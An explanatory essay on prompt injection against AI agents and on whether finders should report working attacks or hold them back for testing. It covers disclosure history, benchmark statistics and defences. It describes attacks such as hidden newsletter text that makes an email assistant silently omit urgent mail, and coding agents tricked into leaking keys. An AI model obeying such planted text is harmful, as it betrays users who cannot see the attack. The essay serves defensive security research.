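# Reporting Working Prompt Injection Attacks or Keeping Them Secret for Testing

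## Why a working attack is both a vulnerability and a test item

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI system will read. The system may follow them as though its own user had given them. Many AI systems now handle email, browse websites and change code for their users, so a successful injection can leak documents, delete data or move money.

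Someone who finds a working prompt injection attack has found a security flaw, and the custom in computer security is to report a flaw to whoever can repair it. The attack is also useful for testing AI systems, because testers need attacks that the system's developer has not prepared for, and they run short of them. Reporting the attack lets the developer prepare for it, so it can no longer serve as that kind of test. Security researchers have argued for decades about when to report flaws and when to publish them, but mostly about flaws that, once found, could only be repaired or exploited.

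### How an injection attack reaches an agent

An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a mailbox, a browser or a code repository, to act on a user's behalf. It is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text. The model then writes another request or an answer to the user, and the loop continues until the task is finished.

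The text a model retrieves, such as a stranger's email, is the weak point because it reaches the model in the same stream as the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. Developers label the parts and train their models to ignore orders in outside material, but a trained model only tends to ignore them and isn't guaranteed to.

Suppose a user asks an assistant each morning to summarise the night's email. One urgent message says the building's manager needs to get into the flat before noon. Another message is a newsletter from a stranger, containing white text on a white background that the assistant can read but the user can't see. This text tells the assistant to leave urgent messages out of its summary. If the attack works, the summary arrives on time and reads well, but doesn't mention the manager.

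An injection attack is text planted in material an agent reads that makes the agent act for the attacker. It is also called indirect prompt injection or agent hijacking, the term used by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an email in which hidden text tells the agent to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes reaches every agent that summarises them. Any agent that can both read private data and take action is exposed.

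Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt to get a model to break its own rules, for instance to write malware. In an injection attack, the user does nothing wrong and may see only an ordinary reply, as Dziemian (2026) points out in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. Leaving an injection unreported therefore exposes users to an attack they took no part in and probably cannot detect.

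The problem also affects agents in use outside the laboratory. In July 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and that one of the targets was the browser agent Claude for Chrome.

### What the attack is worth to a tester

Testers usually express an agent's resistance as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate means little unless readers know which attempts were counted. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives three rates for one model on one benchmark (a standard set of test items): 4.7% for a single strong attempt, 33.6% for at least one success within ten attempts, and 63% for at least one within a hundred. A company could choose to publish any one of these rates.

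The three figures also do not follow from one another. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 4.7%, that gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rate for a hundred attempts is only 63%, presumably because the average combines situations where an attack soon succeeds with others where it keeps failing however often the attacker tries.

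A second question is whether the developer had already seen the attacks. A developer who has the newsletter from the example can train the model on it or add a filter that catches its wording. The assistant then resists that newsletter and would get a perfect score on a test containing nothing else, but it may still fall for a new one in which another attacker words the same trick differently.

Some invented numbers show how large the error can get. Take a test of 100 attacks, of which the developer has seen 80 and blocked them all. Of the other 20, five succeed. The measured rate is 5%, and the rate for attacks the developer did not know about is 25%. In general, if *s* is the share of seen attacks, the measured rate is

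*s* × (success rate on seen attacks) + (1 − *s*) × (success rate on unseen attacks),

and as *s* grows, the result describes the developer's diligence with old reports more than the agent's behaviour towards a new attacker. Criminals are under no obligation to use old attacks.

Testers therefore want a held-out attack set, which is kept from the developers of the tested systems so that the results show how those systems handle attacks they were not prepared for. Once a developer has seen an attack, resisting it no longer shows resistance to unseen attacks, though the attack can still be used to check whether a repair works and keeps working. Anthropic, which sells agents and has no interest in making them look weak, warns that fixed datasets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. CAISI likewise holds that security tests have to keep changing, because real attackers look for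 new methods and adapt them to particular targets.

Recent figures for one model give a rough indication of the effect's size, but they are not conclusive. In July, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a success rate of 2.0% within fifteen attempts against Claude Opus 5, on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan builds from attacks in its public competitions. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, after a refresh of the benchmark added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The new attacks may have exposed weaknesses that the older ones missed, or they may simply have been better attacks. The change in Anthropic's set-up, which had an older model answer some of the requests, may also have affected the result.

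An attack set can also be unfair to the models it was developed against. Competitors tailor their attacks to the models they are given, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than models nobody targeted. For this reason, Anthropic leaves models that competitors had targeted out of its comparison. A fair test needs attacks that the developer has not trained against and that nobody tuned to one of the systems being compared.

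### How security researchers report a flaw

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing after a fix or an agreed period. In the newsletter case, the holder of the attack would send it to the assistant's developer through a security contact, explain what it does and which version of the product it worked on, and tell nobody else. The developer would acknowledge the report, try to reproduce the failure, and then work on a fix. In ordinary software that usually means corrected code; for an agent it may mean a filter, a tighter limit on what the assistant can do unasked, or further training on this attack and similar ones. Both sides would keep quiet until the fix is out, an agreed silence called the embargo. Then one or both would publish an account so that users know what happened and other developers can check their own products.

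Without a deadline, a developer could extend the embargo for years. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, publishes 90 days after telling the vendor, or sooner if a fix appears. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, researchers commonly wait only seven days. Actual embargoes vary. Researchers kept one attack on web certificates secret for a week, and the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre for seven months.

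The practice grew up around the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in Pittsburgh. The US defence research agency DARPA had it set up in response to the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine and spread across the early internet in November 1988. CERT/CC takes reports from people who find vulnerabilities, works privately with the vendor, and normally publishes alongside the vendor's own advisory. If the vendor refuses to act or cannot be reached, CERT/CC typically publishes 45 days after first trying to make contact.

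Individual hackers wrote their own disclosure rules. The best known early example is RFPolicy, which a security consultant calling himself Rain Forest Puppy published in 2000. If a vendor didn't answer a report within five working days, it could expect the finder to publish the bug. A vendor that did answer could expect help reproducing the bug, and a delay in publication if it gave feasible reasons for one. In return, it had to credit the finder.

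These rules grew out of a dispute over full disclosure, the position that researchers should publish the details of a flaw to everyone as early as possible. Its defenders argued that customers cannot demand a repair for a flaw they have not heard of, that vendors have little reason to pay for repairs nobody demands, and that administrators cannot protect machines against a danger kept from them. Opponents argued that publishing the details before a patch exists greatly helps unskilled attackers and gives most users nothing they can act on. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called the practice "information anarchy". Bruce Schneier, who quoted the Opus 5 figures above, still called it "a damned good idea" in 2007. Microsoft at first promoted the name "responsible disclosure", which implied that full disclosure was irresponsible, and later asked people to say "coordinated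 disclosure" instead.

Much of the disagreement is about rediscovery, which happens when someone else, possibly a criminal, independently finds the same flaw or technique. An embargo does users little harm if only the finder knows about the flaw, whereas publication would help attackers exploit it. But if criminals already know, the embargo only keeps the information from their victims. Neither side could usually tell which was the case, and a deadline for publication is a compromise between the two assumptions.

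Both camps agreed that the vendor should eventually know. Retention, which means knowingly keeping a working attack unreported, was mainly practiced by criminals and firms that sell attacks, and the security profession has tended to judge it harshly even when the motive was research or law enforcement. In 2014, CERT/CC's parent institute drew criticism because its researchers had apparently withheld weaknesses in Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, from its maintainers. A tester who keeps the newsletter secret to get a better measurement has a more respectable motive than an attack broker, but leaves the mailbox owner just as unprotected.

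A disclosure programme also differs from a bug bounty, although the same web page may advertise both. Through a disclosure programme, a company tells outsiders where to send a report and how it will handle it, and often promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope. Payment has been contentious since at least 2009, when three well-known researchers launched a campaign under the slogan "No More Free Bugs", arguing that companies profited from work they did not pay for. A company may run a disclosure programme and pay nothing, and an attack outside a bounty's scope can still be worth reporting. AI companies now attach terms to payment that affect what a holder may do with the attack afterwards.

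### The same report does both

If the holder reports the newsletter that hides the manager's message and the developer acts, the mailbox owner and everyone else who uses the assistant will get their urgent mail again. But the developer will have seen the newsletter and probably trained on it or filtered for it, so next month's test can include it only to check the repair. If the holder keeps it secret, next month's result will provide some evidence about how the assistant handles unseen attacks, but anyone who discovers the same trick in the meantime can use it on the owner.

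To fix the flaw, the developer needs to know the attack's wording, where the text was hidden, and why the model treated it as authoritative. These are more or less the same details that spoil the test, so the holder cannot report only the information that protects people. A vaguer report would do less damage to the test but would probably also be less useful for fixing the flaw.

Most people would, without much thought, report an attack that involved one newsletter and one mailbox. The choice gets harder when a research group holds hundreds or thousands of attacks, and companies and governments rely on its measurements to decide which agents are safe enough to use.

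### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan was in that position in March 2026, when it published the results of its Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. It had designed this public competition with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, as well as several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 leading models, according to Dziemian's summary for the organiser.

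The organisers prepared 41 simulated scenarios. In some, the agent used tools such as an email account, a shop or the controls of a house. In others, it wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Participants picked a scenario and a model whose name the organisers had hidden, then wrote text to plant in something the agent would read. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model graded its visible reply. For the newsletter in the example to pass both checks, the urgent message would have had to be missing and the summary could not reveal that.

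| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | |
|---|---|
| Participants | 464 |
| Attempts, after removal of duplicates | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | 8,648 |
| Models attacked | 13 |
| Simulated scenarios | 41 |
| Lowest success rate | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Highest success rate | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

About 3.2% of attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least some of the time. These rates count all attempts, including clumsy ones, which is why Claude Opus 4.5's rate is 0.5% here but 4.7% in the benchmark of strong attacks. In other respects, the competition favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers had also asked for the companies' additional filters to be off. The 0.5% figure is not the chance that a particular email gets through to a particular mailbox. But as Dziemian also points out, an agent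 that reads thousands of outside documents a day gives attackers many chances to succeed, even at a low rate.

The holder's dilemma applies to the 8,648 successful attacks. Developers might learn from each one and testers might reuse it, so Gray Swan had to decide who would get which attacks. It divided them among companies, government institutes and the public, and held some back for future tests.

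Developers have since replaced the models in the Arena with newer ones, so its rates no longer describe current products. Anthropic, for example, has gone from Claude Opus 4.5 to the models announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On the refreshed September benchmark, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1, the newest model in the comparison, succeeded within fifteen attempts 1.0% of the time. The rate was 9.2% for the best model from any other company and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest.

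## Establishing what the attack breaks and what a fix would stop

A successful Arena entry shows that a model obeys planted text in a simulated mailbox with its developer's extra filters turned off. It doesn't show that real mailboxes are at risk. Before deciding what to do with the newsletter attack, whoever holds it should test it on the assistant people use, measure how often it works, and find out why it works. A developer can fix some flaws within a day, but others can be exploited again the same afternoon by rewording the attack.

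### Reproducing the attack on the real product

The tester should use the product as customers get it, and only accounts of their own, so that any unexpected harm falls on the tester. The newsletter needs two mailboxes, one to send it and one to receive it. The receiving mailbox has the assistant switched on and holds some ordinary mail, plus a made-up message from a made-up building manager. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, took the same precaution when they attacked AI agents that review code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss their projects. For every run, their software created a new project, planted the attack, let the agent work, checked what had changed on GitHub, and deleted the project.

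The tester also needs runs without the attack, because assistants leave things out of summaries for many reasons. If this one also overlooks the manager when there is no newsletter in the inbox, the newsletter may not be the cause. Isbarov and colleagues made this comparison for an attack that hid a security weakness from an AI reviewer. Claude pointed out the weakness when the planted file was absent, but wrote that the code handled the matter appropriately when the file was present.

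The tester's notes should let the developer reproduce the failure. They should cover the exact model, the software around it, the versions and the date, because companies update hosted products without notice. The developer also needs to know who could have planted the injected text, what the agent could see, which accounts and credentials it could use, and how far the surrounding software restricted its access to files and the network. The notes should include the full text of the attack and the effect the tester observed, which is often less severe than the worst imaginable effect.

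Failed attempts belong in the notes too, along with what stopped them. One attack in *GitInject* tried to steal a temporary key that lets the agent comment on a project and sometimes change it. The agent couldn't read the key in the obvious place. When it found a copy elsewhere, a firewall kept it from sending the copy to an outside website. The attack finally worked by having the agent post the key in a comment on the project, where the attacker could read it. A developer who hears only about the comment doesn't learn that the firewall blocked the earlier attempt.

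Several published attacks on coding agents fall short of this standard. For an attack on GitHub to succeed, the attacker has to start the automated job that runs the agent, get text to the agent and deceive the model, and the agent must have enough access to do damage. Many jobs don't start for strangers unless the project's owner has changed a setting. PromptPwnd, a set of attacks that the security firm Aikido published in December 2025, supposedly worked on four AI products, but Aikido demonstrated it on only one. Another firm, Noma, got an agent to leak private projects, but only because the agent held a credential for the whole organisation. GitHub's default credential would have limited the agent to the project it was working on. Wang and colleagues identified hundreds of vulnerable jobs by analysing their configuration files, without attacking any live project.

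Three examples can't show what share of published attacks would fail in practice. The weakness in the model may be real in all three, but the reports don't establish the harm to users that their headline claims suggest. Isbarov and colleagues' own results also apply only to projects where a stranger's contribution starts the agent without anyone's approval.

### Why success in a simulator is not enough

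Simulators can miss attacks that work and predict success for attacks that fail. Isbarov and colleagues tried 69 routes by which an attack on a GitHub agent might reach its goal, all of them live, and 14 worked. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that simulates an agent's tools, missed ten of those 14 and predicted success for eight of the 55 that failed. Two other simulators, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, missed all 14. They still matched the live results more often than AgentDojo did (79.7% against 73.9%), because they predicted that every route would fail and most did.

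AgentDojo missed real attacks because its simulated machine had no credential for the agent to find. It also predicted attacks that were impossible on the real machine, because the simulation had no firewall. Nobody built these simulators to imitate GitHub's machines, so their error rates don't carry over to email assistants. But tests of email assistants can go wrong for the same reasons, since a real assistant depends on filters, permissions and confirmation prompts that a simulation may lack.

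A close simulation is still a good place to develop an attack. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced a model that the company had trained to find prompt injections. One of its targets was a vending machine that an AI agent managed in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red refined its attacks on a simulated copy, and OpenAI could only predict that they would work on the real machine until the model used them there. It got an expensive item marked down to 50 cents, had the agent order another worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled a customer's order.

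The notes should also record any special access the testers had. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against misuse in biology. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts and let the testers read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the work relied on non-public tools. Testers find flaws faster with such access, but an ordinary criminal may be unable to find or exploit a flaw that required it to discover.

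### How many runs a reliability claim needs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same newsletter can work one morning and fail the next. Suppose it works in 12 of 20 runs. That is 60%, which looks safely above a threshold of 50%, such as the one OpenAI sets for injection reports to its bug bounty. But 20 runs leave a lot of room for luck. The Wilson interval is a standard way to work out how much:

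[ *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share of successes and *n* is the number of runs. Setting *z* to 1.96 gives a 95% interval, meaning that about 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true rate. For 12 successes in 20 runs, the interval goes from about 39% to 78%, so the tester can't tell whether the attack works more than half the time. If the observed rate stayed at 60%, the tester would need about 100 runs to tell, because 60 successes in 100 give an interval from 50.2% to 69.1%.

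A more reliable attack takes fewer runs to confirm. Fifteen successes in 20 runs put the lower limit on its true success rate at 53%, and five in five put it at 57%. Failures need the same caution. Isbarov and colleagues, who ran each attack five times, point out that five straight failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%.

The formula assumes that the runs don't influence one another and that the product stays the same throughout. An assistant with memory can carry the effect of one newsletter into the next run, so each run should start with a clean account.

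The runs in which the tester discovered the attack shouldn't count either. Someone who tries 200 wordings and keeps the one that worked has chosen it partly by luck, so it will probably do worse next time. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran 2,679 successful attacks selected from the Arena, including on the models they had first worked on. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks that had first worked on them worked again. The share was similar for some of the weakest models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so successful attacks on a hard-to-break model aren't necessarily flukes.

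Each attack got only one rerun per model. A rate of 50% could therefore mean that half the attacks always work and the other half never do, or that every attack works half the time. The difference matters more to a developer who has to reproduce a particular attack than to a criminal who can send the email again.

### A wording, a technique or a design flaw

Once the newsletter works often enough to study, its holder can change one thing at a time to see what the attack depends on. If the attack stops working when a few words change, the holder has found only a specific wording. If it survives rewriting as long as the underlying trick remains, the holder has found a technique that other people can express in many ways. If almost any text would work, because the software gives strangers' text too much authority or lets the agent do too much unasked, the product has a design flaw.

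Dziemian and colleagues found that one Arena participant had produced 63 successful attacks that were nearly identical, with small changes to fit the task. Each used the same technique, which was to tell the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Together the attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The competition counted them as 63 successes, but a developer would want to hear about the single technique they share.

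The main finding of *GitInject* is a design flaw. Coding agents read a configuration file containing the project owner's standing instructions. When a stranger proposes a change to the project, the software may fetch the stranger's version of everything, including the configuration file, and present that file to the agent as though the owner had written it. Isbarov and colleagues put an identically worded request for a secret key in two places. It failed in all five runs on each of three Gemini models when it was in the description of the proposed change, but succeeded five times out of five when it was in the configuration file, so the location must have made the difference.

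However, the categories overlap. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the configuration-file attacks that *GitInject* tried on them. A design flaw helps the attacker, but a well-trained model may still resist the attack.

Developers can respond by blocking known text, retraining the model, or redesigning the product. Blocking is quick and works well against one wording, but it does much less against a technique because an attacker only has to rephrase. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that, on three sets of attacks, detectors that look for known text patterns caught at most about 35% to 45% of the subtler indirect injections. If the flaw is in the product's design, blocking a text delays attackers only briefly, at most.

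Retraining can teach the model to recognise a technique in wordings that weren't in its training data. It takes longer, and some attacks will still get through. Even where the fault is in the design, training may make the model more likely to resist injected instructions, but the developer has to repeat that training for every new or cheaper model it puts into the product.

Redesign limits what the agent can do, whatever instructions the text contains. The developer of the email assistant could have ordinary software list the sender and subject of every unread message below the summary. The newsletter could still corrupt the summary, but the manager's message would appear in the list. The list would make the summary longer, which is a real drawback in a product that people use to read less.

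*GitInject* measures such side effects by testing fixes on nine attacks and five ordinary review tasks. A one-line change that stops GitHub from leaving a key on the agent's machine blocked three attacks and broke none of the ordinary tasks. Combining it with restrictions on the agent's tools and the removal of strangers' configuration files left two attacks working and broke one ordinary task. Limiting automated review to people on a trusted list stopped all nine attacks, but only by denying it to the people whose contributions needed reviewing.

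After a fix, the holder should retry the attack with new wordings. Under the *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of Mindgard, an AI security company, a repair that simple rephrasing defeats may not count as complete. The company allows extra time for retraining if the developer protects users with filters in the meantime. A fix can also miss another route to the same weakness. The Hacker News reported that Google had hardened its Gemini assistant after the security firm SafeBreach attacked it through calendar invitations. SafeBreach's Or Yair then got around the new defences with hostile phone notifications, and Google patched Gemini again.

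### Bargury's case against private reports

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, thinks the routine of private reports and patches misleads people. In April 2025 he argued this in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*.

He starts from the premise that nobody can fix prompt injection. An agent is useful because it can act on what it reads, and anyone who takes control of it can do whatever it could do for its user. Developers choose how much power to give it, and that power creates the risk. He concludes that blocking a particular prompt hardly protects anyone, because another will turn up, often the same day.

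He adds that calling the problem "fixed" is itself harmful, because users and security teams relax and lose the vivid examples that would help them decide how much to entrust to an agent. So he would treat successful injections like malware. When researchers find a new virus, they share it as soon as they can and everyone updates their defences; nobody reports it privately to Microsoft or Apple as a flaw in the operating system.

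Bargury makes an exception for flaws in an agent's architecture. He agrees that a private report can help when developers have taken a risk without noticing. He objects to treating every working prompt as that kind of discovery.

Developers largely accept Bargury's starting premise. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concedes that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. But a developer can reduce a risk without removing it. Bargury's argument also depends on the claim that fixing one attack barely affects the next, which researchers can test.

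The comparison with malware is also imperfect, as Bargury partly acknowledges. Researchers often publish a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a malicious file but can't be used to rebuild it. An injection attack has no useful equivalent. Changing one comma in the text changes its hash, so defenders would need the text itself or a good description of the technique, and a criminal could use either. Publishing the newsletter would let other developers test against it, but it would also give anyone else a working attack.

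His complaint about secrecy has better support. In August 2025, Willison reported in *The Summer of Johann* that many of the agent flaws one researcher had privately disclosed were still unfixed. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes companies that paid for reports of injection flaws but didn't publish advisories. A private report therefore doesn't guarantee that the flaw will be fixed or that users will be warned. Coordinated disclosure addresses this with publication deadlines, if the person reporting the flaw insists on one.

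### Whether fixing one attack stops others

The best early evidence against Bargury's further claim came from research on jailbreaks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started with one successful example of each of six jailbreak techniques. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variations of each, and the researchers trained a classifier on these variations to screen incoming prompts. The attack success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for altered versions, such as a request in Morse code where the example had used a different cipher.

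The average attack success rate after training was 12% with the original examples alone and about 1.3% with all the variations. A simpler defence that looked for patterns in the text did well on attacks of the same kind but much worse on the altered ones. A developer can therefore use one report to protect against a technique by generating the wordings that an attacker might try next.

The developer still needs that first example. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested an existing filter that caught 72% of plainly harmful requests but far fewer when the same requests were disguised in unfamiliar ways. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic now uses the rapid response method in its products. It also found that attackers can sneak misleading examples into the training data that the method generates.

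Peng and colleagues made their altered attacks in advance, so no attacker could study the new classifier and work around it. Jailbreaks are also probably easier to recognise than injections. A request for bomb-making instructions is suspicious in any wording, but an instruction to leave some messages out of a summary would be normal if it came from the user.

Recent injection detectors do generalise, though less impressively. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) covers attacks that take effect only under a certain condition. Its detector caught 88% of attacks assembled from components absent from its training data. It also wrongly flagged 4.7% of harmless documents, which would mean 47 false alarms a day for an assistant that reads 1,000 of them daily. In *BASIS* (2026), a detector trained on one of six types of injection recognised the other five, though none of those attacks was designed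 to evade it. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tested several publicly available detectors on a separate set of attack types, and their accuracy ranged from 73.0% to 93.6%.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025) used automated methods to write thousands of attacks, and Google trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore them. Attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 had succeeded 92% of the time on that model, but they succeeded only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers then ran the same methods against Gemini 2.5 so that the attacks could adapt to its training.

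| Scenario and attack method | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Training nearly eliminated Beam Search attacks, which append odd strings of characters. It was less effective against TAP and Actor-Critic, which write ordinary sentences and revise them after each failure. TAP still succeeded almost every time in the calendar scenario, which used a tool that Google had left out of the training data. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reports the same pattern for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted old attacks well but not new ones that testers developed for it.

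These results support Bargury's position fairly well, but the researchers tested the model without the safeguards in Google's products. When they followed the retrieved text with a warning not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. Such a blanket warning can also interfere when the user wants the agent to share something private.

OpenAI has since trained GPT-Red in competition with models that learned to resist it, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had found a technique that plants fake reasoning for the target model to take as its own. OpenAI reports that this technique worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. A drop that large across a whole technique suggests that a fix can stop more than one prompt.

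GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's message instead of in something the agent reads. But the model trained against GPT-Red, so this score overstates how well it resists unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI's tests of indirect injection are more useful to the newsletter's holder. In several of them, covering browsing and developer tools, the model now resists more than 97% of the time. OpenAI also says it kept finding new threats as it expanded the training.

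### The ChatGPT Agent case

A design flaw can disappear much faster. In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. It found two conventional security flaws, but the product's other protections seemed to make them useless to an attacker. When the team combined the flaws with an injection attack, the full chain worked about half the time. It could let an attacker control the computers the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into.

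CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. OpenAI hasn't said what it changed, but it probably repaired the conventional flaws, since a day is very little time to retrain and test a large model. Repairing those flaws would stop the attack even if the model remained just as easy to hijack, because every step of the attack had to work.

The case counts against publishing every successful attack immediately, since users would have spent at least that day exposed to a published method for taking over their sessions. It doesn't contradict Bargury's narrower position, which exempts architectural flaws. His own company, Zenity, acted accordingly in June 2026, when it privately reported a flaw in ChatGPT's agents that let an attacker set up a hidden agent and send it orders by email. OpenAI received the report on 4 June and had fixed the flaw by 8 June, according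 to SecurityWeek.

It is hard for the holder to tell from an attack alone what it has exposed. CAISI first judged the two flaws it had found unexploitable and changed its mind only after further work. A tester who treats the newsletter as one more clever prompt may overlook that the assistant lets hidden text through, or that nothing outside the model checks the summary. The developer can often judge this better because it can see parts of the system that the tester can't.

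### Are the flaws sparse or dense?

Security researchers had a similar argument about ordinary software. In 2014 the security analyst Dan Geer asked whether its flaws were sparse or dense. Fixing one flaw noticeably improves a program that has six, but changes almost nothing if there are 6,000, because an attacker will use another. Geer leaned towards sparse, and proposed that the US government buy up flaws at high prices and publish them so that vendors could repair them.

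Schneier, writing in the same year, thought flaws were plentiful but some were easier to find than others. Several people are likely to find the easy ones, so repairing those is worthwhile even if thousands of obscure ones remain. He expected the largest gains from tools and habits that remove whole classes of flaw at once.

The Arena at first appears to favour the dense view. Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts for every model, even Claude Opus 4.5, against which only about 60 of 12,000 attempts succeeded. If participants had been using up a limited stock of flaws, new successes should have become rarer. With *N* equally findable flaws, the rate of new finds falls in proportion to the share still undiscovered, so it halves once participants have found *N*/2.

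But the organisers discarded an attack as a duplicate only if its text exactly matched an earlier one on the same model and scenario. A participant could change a word and score again, as the participant who wrote the 63 simulation attacks more or less did. The possible texts are practically endless, so we would expect a constant rate even if all the attacks relied on a handful of techniques. The curves also steepened for some models once participants had found a trick that worked widely, and growing skill could have hidden any depletion. The constant rate is therefore good evidence that wordings are dense, but it doesn't establish whether techniques are.

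GPT-Red's results provide a little evidence. On OpenAI's copy of the Arena, human participants broke GPT-5.1 in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red broke it in 84%. Most scenarios therefore contained weaknesses that the human attackers had missed, which suggests that even a large competition leaves many weaknesses undiscovered. Yet later training made at least one whole technique much less successful, as we would expect if many wordings exploit the same weakness.

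A direct test would group successful attacks by technique, retrain the model against those already found, and measure how quickly attackers found new ones. The Arena's organisers didn't retrain the models between attempts, so their data can't show whether reporting the first thousand successes would have made the next thousand harder to find.

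## Estimating what users risk while the attack stays unreported

Keeping the newsletter attack secret harms users only if somebody else finds the same trick and uses it. The holder can't see whether this is happening, but can estimate the risk by breaking it into parts.

The expected harm from waiting to report is the harm from one month of exploitation, times the number of months of exploitation the delay is likely to add, times the share of that exploitation a fix would have stopped. That share can be close to 100% for a conventional flaw like those in ChatGPT Agent, and close to zero if the developer only blocks one wording of the attack.

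The harm in a month depends on how many people let the assistant read mail from strangers, how many of them an attacker reaches, how often the attack works, and what the agent can do when it works. The developer knows how many mailboxes the assistant reads, but an outsider usually has to guess. Dziemian and colleagues cite a survey in which 62% of organisations were experimenting with AI agents, but many of those agents may never read email from strangers. The holder can more easily find out what the agent can do, by checking a test account. An assistant that only writes summaries can hide the manager's message, while one that also sends mail could forward the whole inbox.

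The number of months of exploitation is harder to estimate because it depends on how quickly someone else finds the attack and how soon that person uses it, and there is little direct evidence about either.

### What people have planted on the web

The most detailed count of injection attacks outside the laboratory comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injection attacks. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses and gave 27,860 matches. Many of these were harmless, such as tutorials that quote an attack, so two reviewers sorted through them and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet,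 supplied another 3,312, for a total of 15,387.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Corrupting or disrupting an AI system's work | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Exposing automated visitors as AI | 3,096 |
| Overriding instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, page or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Some injections have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. Most of the text seems to come from people who don't want AI systems copying their pages. Website operators placed 78.4% of it themselves, often as an instruction to return random numbers or other rubbish. Only 13 injections tried to steal data, and nine of those asked just for the AI system's own instructions. Another 157, which the table counts under disruption, told the system to run a command, such as one that deletes a database.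 Together, these two groups make up about 1% of the total.

The text also rarely worked. In 5,200 trials, Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages that contained it. The highest success rate was 8%, when smaller models received the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. But a model that summarises a web page can do little damage, so the trials don't measure the risk to users of an agent with access to a mailbox.

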